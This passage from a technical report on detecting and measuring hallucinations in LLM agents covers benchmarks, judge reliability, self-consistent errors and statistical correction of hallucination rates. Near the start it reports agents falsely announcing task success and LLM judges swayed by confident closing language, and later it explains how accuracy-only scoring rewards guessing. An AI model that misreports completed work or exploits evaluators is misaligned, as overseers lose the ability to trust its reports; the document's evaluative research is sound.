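*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar weakness in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures the agent announced success in its closing message. Advani tested five LLM judges on a sample, using five prompts and another version that included the full task specification. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished the task. A simple classifier based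 on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

These results are a reason to look up the refund call directly instead of asking a judge whether the agent succeeded. The lookup won't catch every false success, though. Advani identified false successes by phrases such as "has been processed" in the closing messages of failed runs, so in some of those runs the agent may have made a real call with the wrong arguments.

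False success made up 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail. Model developers now test for it too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its published reports on Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behaviour.

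### Checking calls and results

Software can check every tool call against the tool's definition to confirm that the tool exists, the required arguments are present, and each value has the right type. An invented order number with the right number of digits passes these tests, so the software should also check that the number appeared earlier in the conversation or in a tool's result.

*StateMirror* (2026) identified 9,595 hallucinated tool calls by coding agents, only 12.7% of which broke the required format. Most relied on a false assumption about the agent's environment, such as that a file existed, which software can check directly. Agents that recovered took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to make a sound attempt, but in 30.3% of cases the agent never tried again. The study found these calls through error messages, so it would have missed an invented value that happened to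 work.

An agent often restates a tool's result, and it may do so incorrectly. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish between values that contradict the result, such as "Miami" when the tool returned "Gonzaga", invented facts, and commentary that goes beyond the result. Software can compare names and amounts with the result field by field, but free text needs the groundedness checks used on final answers.

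A team could run a groundedness check after every step, and a good one would catch the note about membership at step 3. But false alarms add up over steps as they do over claims. If the check has a specificity of 90% and its mistakes are independent, only 35% of sound ten-step runs would pass unflagged.

### AgentHallu: which step caused the wrong answer?

The note about membership leads the agent to search for the wrong terms, get misleading results and give a false reply. Several of these steps look wrong in hindsight, but an engineer needs to find the one that led to the others.

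For the AgentHallu benchmark, Liu and colleagues define that step as the earliest one where correcting it, and letting the agent continue from there, would change a wrong final answer to a right one. In the headphones example, this is step 3, because correcting the note there would lead the agent to the 30-day rule.

The 693 runs come from seven agent frameworks, average 7.6 steps, and cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use. Of these runs, 443 contain a hallucination. Annotators read each run to find the step that caused the hallucination, with help from solutions that language models had drafted from the correct answer. They initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time.

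Liu and colleagues then gave the runs to 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often the models named the right step in a hallucinated run.

| Kind of hallucination | Average of 5 proprietary models | Best single model | Average of 8 open models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 26.9% | 31.3% (GPT-5) | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 34.6% | 45.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11.0% | 8.8% |
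| Reasoning | 54.9% | 64.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 47.9% | 61.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 17.0% | 7.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 19.4% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| All | 35.7% | 41.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 10.9% | 8.7% |

Human interaction errors are those where the user supplied wrong information and the agent passed it on. Tool use is by far the hardest category. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to track how each call changes the environment's state. Tool use errors also include calls that the agent should have made and didn't, so the judge has to notice that a call is missing.

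For the three models that Liu and colleagues compared by run length, average accuracy at finding the false step fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of 11 or more. Showing the judge one step at a time, and stopping at the first hallucination it reported, raised accuracy from 24.3% to 36.6% but nearly tripled the text the models had to read. This method didn't help with the simpler task of deciding whether a run contained a hallucination at all, where GPT-5 did slightly better when shown the whole run.

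These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues first gave the runs to four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and discarded every run on which all four agreed, which removed most of the easy cases. Newer models may also do better.

### HaluCheck: planted errors in text and agent runs

Natural hallucinations are uncommon and take a lot of work to label, so Qiu and colleagues planted errors instead. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has about 43,000 pairs in English and Chinese, each with a sound example and an altered one. It tests judges on written facts and agent runs.

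For the text half, language models altered Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. They attached a fact to the wrong person or place, changed a number or date, or added an invented detail. The changes range from obvious, such as moving a band from Tel Aviv to Reykjavik, to subtle, such as changing 29 weeks in the charts to 28. A separate set describes people, places and events that don't exist.

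For the agent half, the models planted a planning, tool-use or perception error in each of the real runs taken from five public collections. Qiu and colleagues kept an example only if three models all rated it highly. In a manual check of 100 examples per set, 92.2% of the planted errors in English runs were valid, compared with 84.1% in Chinese runs.

A judge can answer "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" earns half a point:

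accuracy = (correct answers + 0.5 × uncertain answers) / all answers

Half the test examples contain an error, so a judge that always answers "uncertain" scores 50%, the same as guessing. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

| Judge | English text | English agent runs | Chinese text | Chinese agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 50.5% |
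| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 65.8% | 68.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5% | 70.6% | 59.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 66.6% | 52.8% | 54.9% |

The highest scores in the study are about 85% on English text, 72% on English agent runs and 65% on Chinese agent runs. On the Chinese runs, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 45% and 55%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never answered "uncertain" and scored exactly 50%, the same score a model would get by flagging every run. Invalid examples would lower a perfect judge's score by only about eight points, so they can't explain results this low.

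More than half of the models judged English agent runs better than English text, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that agent runs are harder to judge. Their conclusion does hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judging text takes knowledge of the world that small models lack, but the evidence against a planted error in an agent run is usually in the run itself, where an eight-billion-parameter model can sometimes find it.

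The half credit for "uncertain" answers matters most for the invented people and places. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a recall of 53.4% on the English set, but it called only 6.8% of the entries hallucinated and answered "uncertain" for the other 93.2%. GPT-5 mini called 93.4% hallucinated. Every entry in this set is false, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 mini would also reject real people it doesn't recognize.

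Locating an error was harder than detecting one. On English text, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 42.9% for finding the altered words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 73.0%. On English agent runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the correct turn in 76.2% of the altered runs it had correctly flagged. This score excludes the altered runs it missed, so it found the turn in a smaller share of all altered runs.

Planning errors were the hardest to detect. On average, the models flagged 73.3% of them, compared with 82.4% of tool-use errors and 83.9% of misread results. In AgentHallu, tool-use errors were the hardest to detect, perhaps because a natural tool error may be a missing call, while a planted one leaves a visible wrong value in the call.

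Qiu and colleagues tested reasoning and web search on text, using five Qwen3 models. Letting the models reason before answering improved detection, location and correction, but made them less likely to answer "uncertain" about invented subjects. Web search generally helped more than reasoning, especially for the weaker models, though a weak model with search could still do worse than a strong one without it.

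Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on 5,000 examples for each task. Both improved on HaluCheck's test sets. On outside data, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent runs, which suggests that they had partly learned to recognise how HaluCheck's errors were made.

To test whether planted errors can stand in for natural ones, Qiu and colleagues also ran all 14 models on natural hallucinations and compared the two sets of scores. For accuracy, the correlation was 0.95 on English text and 0.87 on Chinese text, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

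The evidence for agent runs is mixed. When AgentHallu's runs were the natural set, the correlation was 0.87 for recall and 0.72 for precision, but 0.17 for accuracy. One possible reason is that 64% of AgentHallu's runs are hallucinated, so frequent flagging scores better on it than on HaluCheck. Whatever the cause, HaluCheck accuracy alone isn't enough for a company to choose a judge for its agents.

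### Locating faults in longer traces

Researchers who debug agents study the same problem under the name "failure attribution". Their benchmarks include errors of every kind, not only hallucinations.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, each with one step that people marked as the decisive error. *DeFA* (2026) tested three models as judges that read a run step by step. They found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs, came within one step in about 41%, and came within three steps in about 60%, so an engineer who reads the step a judge names and three steps on either side will see the decisive error more often than not. That saves a lot of reading in a run of 100 steps but almost none in a run of eight. The judges' task is also easier than live monitoring, because every run in Who&When failed.

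According to *ReCast* (2026), a much larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. The responsible step is therefore known, but the errors are planted, as in HaluCheck.

False steps are even harder to find in coding runs. In *CodeTracer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 without special tools had an F1 of 16.2% for finding the incorrect steps, and 13.2% on the hardest runs.

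TRAIL instead marks every error in a trace. It has 841 errors in 148 traces from agents that were answering research questions or repairing software. Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks gave these traces to GPT-5.4 in two ways. In one, the model read the whole trace at once. In the other, their framework had it assess individual spans and then added some assessments of the whole run.

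| | Research: right span | Research: right span and error type | Software: right span | Software: right span and error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Deepchecks' framework | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The improvement is plausible, since AgentHallu's judges also did better when judging one step at a time. GPT-5.4 could not judge 22.6% of the software traces whole because they were too long for it to read. But each percentage score measures precision, the share of *reported* errors that match a human label, so a judge that reported only the most obvious errors could score well while missing most of the others.

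TRAIL's labels are also inconsistent. In one run the agent repeated the same malformed call, and the annotators marked the error on the tool's span at steps 4 and 5 but on the model's span at steps 6 and 7. Even an excellent judge would lose points on labels like these, so scores above 80% are surprisingly high. A replication by another group would be valuable.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports poor results for GPT-4o, now an old model, as a judge on 143 of the same traces. Given the name, status and attributes of each step, it never chose the exact false step, and it came within two steps of it in 18% of traces. Always choosing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the software ones.

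At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues report that, on their own test workflows, their system found the faulty step in all 72 faulty runs and raised no alarm in the 24 runs without faults. They planted a few known kinds of fault, such as skipping a policy check, and their software recorded snapshots of the system's state as well as messages and tool calls. The runs were also short, averaging eight tool steps without intervention, while the software runs in *TRAJDEBUG* averaged 120 steps.

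## Which false answers pass every check, and why?

An automatic check compares an answer with a reference, such as a retrieved document, other answers from the same model, or another model's assessment. A false answer passes if the reference contains the same error. Some answers also pass because they mislead by omission, or because there is nothing to compare them with.

### An outdated policy

Suppose the shop shortened its return window for non-members from 30 days to 14 last month. It published the change on a new page, but the agent's search still finds the old page. A non-member whose headphones arrived 20 days ago asks whether she can send them back, and the agent replies, "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery."

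When an agent answers from a shop's outdated policy page, the page supports the false answer, so the answer passes both a groundedness check and number matching. Repeating the last model call doesn't help, because every sample draws on the same page. A probe has little to detect, since the model is copying its source correctly. Even a judge that had learned the shop's policy in training would probably have learned the old version.

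Belikova and Rykov judge factuality against W_t, the state of the world at time t. By that standard, the 30-day reply was true two months ago and is false now, although the agent, the page and the wording have not changed.

There seem to be no published figures on how often live agents quote outdated pages. A company can't estimate the rate from its groundedness scores either, because replies that quote outdated pages pass the groundedness check.

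The best remedies apply before the model writes its answer. The shop can give each page start and end dates and have the search skip expired pages, or the agent can fetch the rule from the system that approves returns. Either way, someone has to keep the dates or the system current. Telling the model to follow the newest page works only if the search returns both the old page and the new one.

### The same wrong answer every time

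Checks that compare samples miss a false answer that the model repeats every time, such as an IPX7 rating in all ten samples.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all share its meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Errors that sampling can't catch therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

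Tan and colleagues also tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's 0.46 is expected almost by definition, because self-consistent errors never vary across samples and some correct answers do. The rows for token probabilities and probes are more informative, because these methods don't compare samples and still did worse on these errors.

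Stronger models show the same pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question on the American law school admission test. Across 1,037 questions, majority voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers. When the best models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of questions, and voting raised their scores by four or five percentage points.

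*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. Of those majority answers, 48% were wrong, compared with 52% of its majority answers overall, so strong agreement gave little assurance that an answer was correct.

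That 48% shouldn't be applied to a shop, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were written to be hard. The samples came from 53 students who used their own prompts and did not log the model's exact version, although a smaller rerun with a logged version gave similar results. Some of the agreement also came from the model's bias toward options in certain positions, which can't happen when a customer asks an open question.

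For open questions, the best evidence comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026). They put 4,326 short factual questions to four models from late 2025. In a second condition, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The paper gives each model's accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, from which the error rates below are calculated.

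| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Share of errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | About a third |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | About a third |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | About a third |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | About two thirds |

More samples would presumably catch more errors. But Grok 4 lost about a quarter of its correct answers even with this light check, and it would lose more with a stricter one.

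Extra samples help less if the model favours one wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates how much agreement among wrong answers this preference alone would produce. In the open-weight models it covers, the preference accounted for nearly all of that agreement, so further samples would mostly have repeated the same wrong answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this appears to make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers, drawn at random, are the same:

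C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples for the question and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. If six samples are wrong, four giving IPX7 and two giving IPX4, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of questions), typically by about 0.13. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's average C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The rise persisted on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, so it wasn't just a result of the reasoning mode failing on different questions.

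Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. A company that switches to a reasoning model should therefore get fewer false answers, but its sampling check will probably catch a smaller share of them. Token probabilities may also need retesting, because in the smaller Qwen3 a high probability for the answer pointed to a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

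A second model is the most promising remedy. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ was chosen on validation data. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88, and the Llama probe alone reached 0.87. The last result is encouraging for customers of closed models, who can't probe the model they use but can probe an open one.

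### When the judge is wrong too

A second model used as a judge helps only where its errors differ from the first model's. If both models have wrongly learned that the headphones are rated IPX7, the judge will pass the false reply.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Whenever the marker and another model gave the same wrong answer, that answer counted as correct. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong when the key was mistaken.

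Using a different provider reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict, at least for the two smaller Claude models. This is compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues report, because two models can share few errors and still share more than independent models would.

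Even judges built in different ways can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary LLM judges with commercial models built to grade work against written criteria. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, Jev, even when set to high effort. A second vendor's grading model also made correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded work. Shared training could explain this, but so could unclear criteria or disagreement among the human graders, and the data are not enough to tell these causes apart.

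For a company considering a second judge, the benefit depends on how many false answers both judges would miss. If each judge independently missed 20% of false answers, only 4% would get past both. If the second judge missed half of what the first one missed, 10% would get past both.

A judge may also favour an answer for its style, though there is less evidence for this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their choices learn the same preference. LLM judges usually go through this kind of training, so they could plausibly learn it too, but this is an inference rather than a measurement of judges. Advani's customer-service tests offer more direct evidence, because the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of success. Ding also cites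 earlier work in which models favoured their own outputs.

The best protection against both problems is to give the judge evidence. If the judge is given the manufacturer's page and must quote the rating before giving a verdict, a false belief or a polished sentence has less influence. A team can test for style bias by rewriting known false answers in a hedged and a confident tone and comparing how often each version passes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating every pairing of model and judge against known correct answers, which matters even more when a company uses the verdicts to estimate a hallucination rate.

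### True statements that mislead

A customer asks whether she can return headphones that arrived 12 days ago, and mentions that she has used them for a week. The agent replies, "Yes, the shop accepts returns within 14 days of delivery." This is true, but under its policy the shop also deducts $15 for an opened box. She posts the headphones back expecting a full refund.

A claim checker passes this reply, and under the formal definition in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* it isn't a hallucination, because none of its claims is false. A detector that marks unsupported words also has nothing to mark. Semantic entropy might rise if some samples mentioned the deduction and others didn't, but not if every sample left it out.

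Ivanov et al. and Qiu et al. both classify omissions as a kind of agent error, but neither study measures how often omissions mislead customers of a live system.

One partial remedy is to reverse the check by having a judge list the policy conditions that apply to this customer and then look for each one in the reply. Deciding which conditions matter is difficult, because a strict judge would demand every exception in every answer. For common questions, a fixed checklist is more predictable. The shop could require any reply that approves a return to state the deadline, the deductions, and who pays the postage.

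### Nothing to look up

The headphones' manufacturer released a software update this morning, and a customer asks whether it stops the crackling in her left earpiece. The agent says it does. Neither the shop's pages nor the manufacturer's site describes the update yet, and the model's training data ended months ago. In another conversation, a customer asks whether her sister has already returned the pair they bought together. The answer is in the sister's account, which the agent is not allowed to open.

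A strict groundedness check would flag both replies as unsupported, but it would also flag true replies. If the team has told its judge to ignore unsupported claims, both will pass. A public search would find nothing relevant. Semantic entropy can still be calculated, but it can be low even when the model has no information about the update.

For questions like these, the checker should be able to return "cannot verify" as a separate verdict, and the agent should say that it doesn't know. If the only problem is that the fact is too recent, the team can also keep the reply and check it again a week later, once the manufacturer has published its notes, which is too late for the first customer but may help the next one.

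In a summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, however good models and search become, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. But they say hallucinations are still avoidable, since a model can decline to answer.

### Why models guess instead of declining

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain these errors in two parts, one for each main stage of training.

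In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. They start from the fact that a language model gives every possible response a probability, so anyone can turn it into a classifier that labels a response valid when its probability is above a threshold. They then relate how often the model writes something false to how often this classifier is wrong:

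err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated responses that are false, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses. δ, which pretraining tends to keep small, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are.

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is tiny. If the model had no information about the person and never declined to answer, the classifier's error rate, err_iiv, would be about 0.5, and nearly every date the model wrote would be wrong.

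A model can learn grammar and spelling from patterns in other examples, but birthdays follow no such pattern. It can answer correctly only about birthdays it has seen, and is more likely to do so if it has seen them often. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers.

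The second part of the explanation is that later training, which is supposed to correct such errors, only partly succeeds because developers choose between models largely by accuracy. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. On the same factual questions as in the consistency test, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

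One proposal is for each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. The consistency check lowered all four models' accuracy when the questions gave no penalty, but it improved their scores at every stated penalty. A developer judged on plain accuracy therefore has a reason to leave such a check out.

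Whether a detector can catch a wrong answer depends partly on why the model got it wrong. A guess about a fact that rarely appears in the training data will often change from sample to sample, as the birthdays did, so sampling can catch it. Other errors come from how the model represents its input. Models process text as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters hard. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1. The proof doesn't cover falsehoods repeated in the training text, because it assumes error-free data.

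### What a detector can learn from true statements

Companies have plenty of correct answers on which to train a detector. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that in an idealised setting, training on correct answers alone usually can't work, however much data and computing time are available.

In this setting, K is the set of all true statements and G is the set of statements that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector has a list of candidates for K, without any indication of which is correct. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement turns up eventually. It can also check whether any given statement is in G or in a particular candidate. After each true statement it receives, it guesses whether the model hallucinates,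 and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector can succeed if and only if K can be identified from the true statements. Mathematicians have studied that problem since the 1960s and know that it is unsolvable for most lists of candidates. It is unsolvable because some candidates contain everything in K and more, so no true statement rules them out.

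For example, the shop may limit returns to any number of days after delivery, or have no limit. The agent agrees to a return however many days have passed. The detector must work out whether the agent is wrong, but it sees only returns the shop has accepted.

1. Suppose the detector keeps seeing returns from days 1 to 30 and nothing later. It must eventually conclude that the limit is 30 days and the agent hallucinates, or it would fail in the case where that is true.
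2. A return from day 31 then arrives. The limit could now be 31 days, so after enough repeats the detector must reach the same conclusion again.
3. This can go on for day 32, day 33 and every later day. If the shop has no limit, the agent was right all along, and the detector has raised false alarms without end.

A single refused return on day 31 would have settled the matter. (The illustration in the paper, where each candidate consists of the multiples of some number, is a slip. That list is learnable, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the right number. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

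The second theorem covers detectors that also receive false statements labelled as false. These detectors can succeed for every list of candidates by checking whether G contains any of the statements labelled false and reporting a hallucination as soon as they find one.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications strengthen the impossibility result, since a task that is impossible with perfect data won't become easier with messy data. But deployed detectors have evidence about the particular case, which the theory leaves out. The shop's judge has the order record and the returns policy, so it doesn't need to infer the truth from examples. The result is therefore most relevant to detectors that work without such evidence.

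The positive result is also less useful in practice than it sounds. It concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood. The shop already knows that its agent does, and needs to know whether a particular reply is false. The theorem also assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label and that the truth never changes, but annotators miss errors and return policies change. Real detectors generalise from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled answers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will do so correctly. The questions Karbasi and colleagues leave open include how many labelled errors are enough and how well detection works when some labels are wrong.

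Still, the advice to collect labelled errors fits the experiments, in which probes trained on labelled answers did better than those trained without labels.

### One name for several tasks

Labelled errors are useful only if the labels mark the kind of error a company wants to catch. Belikova and Rykov argue that "hallucination detection" covers several different tasks, and that a detector's score depends on the test as well as the detector. They compare tests in three respects.

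Test results depend partly on the unit being scored. Some tests ask for one verdict per answer, while others score each claim or ask for the exact false words. In one example, the same marked text scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the correct labels apply to characters, words, named entities or sentences.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. Belikova and Rykov propose a rule that gives credit whenever the marked text falls inside a stretch that an annotator marked. They show its weakness by marking a single character in each stretch, which scores a perfect 1.00 under their rule and 0.03 under a common measure of overlap.

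Tests also differ in where their errors come from. Some use natural errors, as RAGTruth does, and others use planted ones. The test set PsiloQA falls in between because it withholds the text needed to answer, which provokes more errors than normal use would. The way a test is built can also inflate its scores. For example, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found leaked answers that had this effect.

Finally, tests differ in how they label answers. When a test labels answers only as hallucinated or not, contradictions and unsupported additions get the same label. If such a test contains few unsupported additions, a detector could score well by catching contradictions while missing most of the additions.

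A high score on RAGTruth doesn't show whether a check would catch replies based on the shop's outdated policy, because RAGTruth treats the supplied text as correct. To test for that failure, the shop would have to label each reply against the policy in force on the day the agent sent it. To test for omissions, it would need to label what each reply should have contained, because a list of false words doesn't show what is missing.

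## How is the hallucination rate of a live system measured?

The hallucination rate is the share of an agent's answers that are hallucinated. A company needs it to tell whether a new model or prompt has made the agent better or worse, but many companies don't have it. In *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of IT professionals could not measure the quality of their agents' output.

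Online evaluation means scoring live traffic, as opposed to a fixed test set before release. To get a rate from it, a team works through five steps:

1. Choose a sample of the answers that the agent sent in some period, such as a month.
2. Run the detector on the sample.
3. Have people label a much smaller number of answers, with the order records and policies in front of them.
4. Use those labels to correct the detector's rate for its mistakes.
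5. Repeat with the same sampling rule, detector and prompt, so that one month's figure is comparable with the next.

Suppose the shop's agent sends 100,000 answers a month and 2% of them, or 2,000, are hallucinated. The shop wants to estimate this rate. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, close to the better results on RAGTruth.

### Which answers to score

In a random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the hallucinated share of the sample matches that of the traffic, within sampling error. But a random sample of 5,000 answers would contain only about 100 hallucinated ones, so most of the answers the judge checked would be sound.

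Langfuse advises judging every answer that the free rules flag, plus a sample of the rest. This finds more errors for the money but distorts the hallucination rate. Suppose the rules flag 10,000 of the shop's answers, including 800 of the hallucinated ones, and the judge also reads 5% of the other 90,000. Even a perfect judge would find 860 hallucinations (800 among the flagged answers and 60 in the sample) in 14,500 answers. That is 5.9%, about three times the true rate. The figure would also change whenever somebody edited the rules.

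Weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects the estimate. Every answer that the rules flagged went to the judge, so each counts once, while each answer from the 5% sample counts 20 times. The estimate is then 800 + 60 × 20 = 2,000 hallucinations, which is correct. According to *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), this kind of weighting gives unbiased estimates from many unequal sampling schemes.

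Reweighting works only if every answer had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the judge read only flagged answers, the other 1,200 hallucinations could never enter the sample, and reweighting could not account for them. A folder of bad replies that employees happened to notice has the same problem.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for systems that rarely fail. Software learns which kinds of case fail most often, samples more of them, and reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. It also samples some cases from the ordinary mix, because a failure of a kind it almost never sampled would otherwise get a very large weight.

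### A 2% rate that reads as 11.4%

If the shop runs its detector on all 100,000 answers, it gets these results:

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged answers are hallucinated, because sound answers are so common that the 10% flagged by mistake far outnumber the 80% of hallucinated answers that are caught. A dashboard that plots the flagged share would show 11.4%, nearly six times the true rate of 2%. Datadog's product displays a raw count of this kind, which Eom and Biswas describe as the total number of detected hallucinations and its trend over time.

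Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Let θ be the true hallucination rate, p the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flagged answers are either hallucinations that the detector caught or sound answers that it flagged by mistake:

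p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70 = 0.02, or 2%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often.

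### How far to trust the corrected rate

The correction is exact only if the shop knows the detector's true sensitivity and specificity, but it has to estimate both from answers that people have labelled. Suppose it estimated specificity from 200 sound answers, of which the detector left 180 unflagged. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±4.2 points. The correction multiplies an error in specificity by (1 − θ) / J, which is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4. This gives the hallucination rate a margin of about ±6 points and an interval from −4% to 8%. The data are therefore compatible with any rate from zero to four times the shop's 2%.

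A small error in specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the shop estimated specificity at 92%, the corrected rate would be 4.7%, and at 88% it would be an impossible −0.9%. Errors in sensitivity matter much less here because so few answers are hallucinated. Estimating sensitivity at 70% gives a rate of 2.3%, and estimating it at 90% gives 1.8%.

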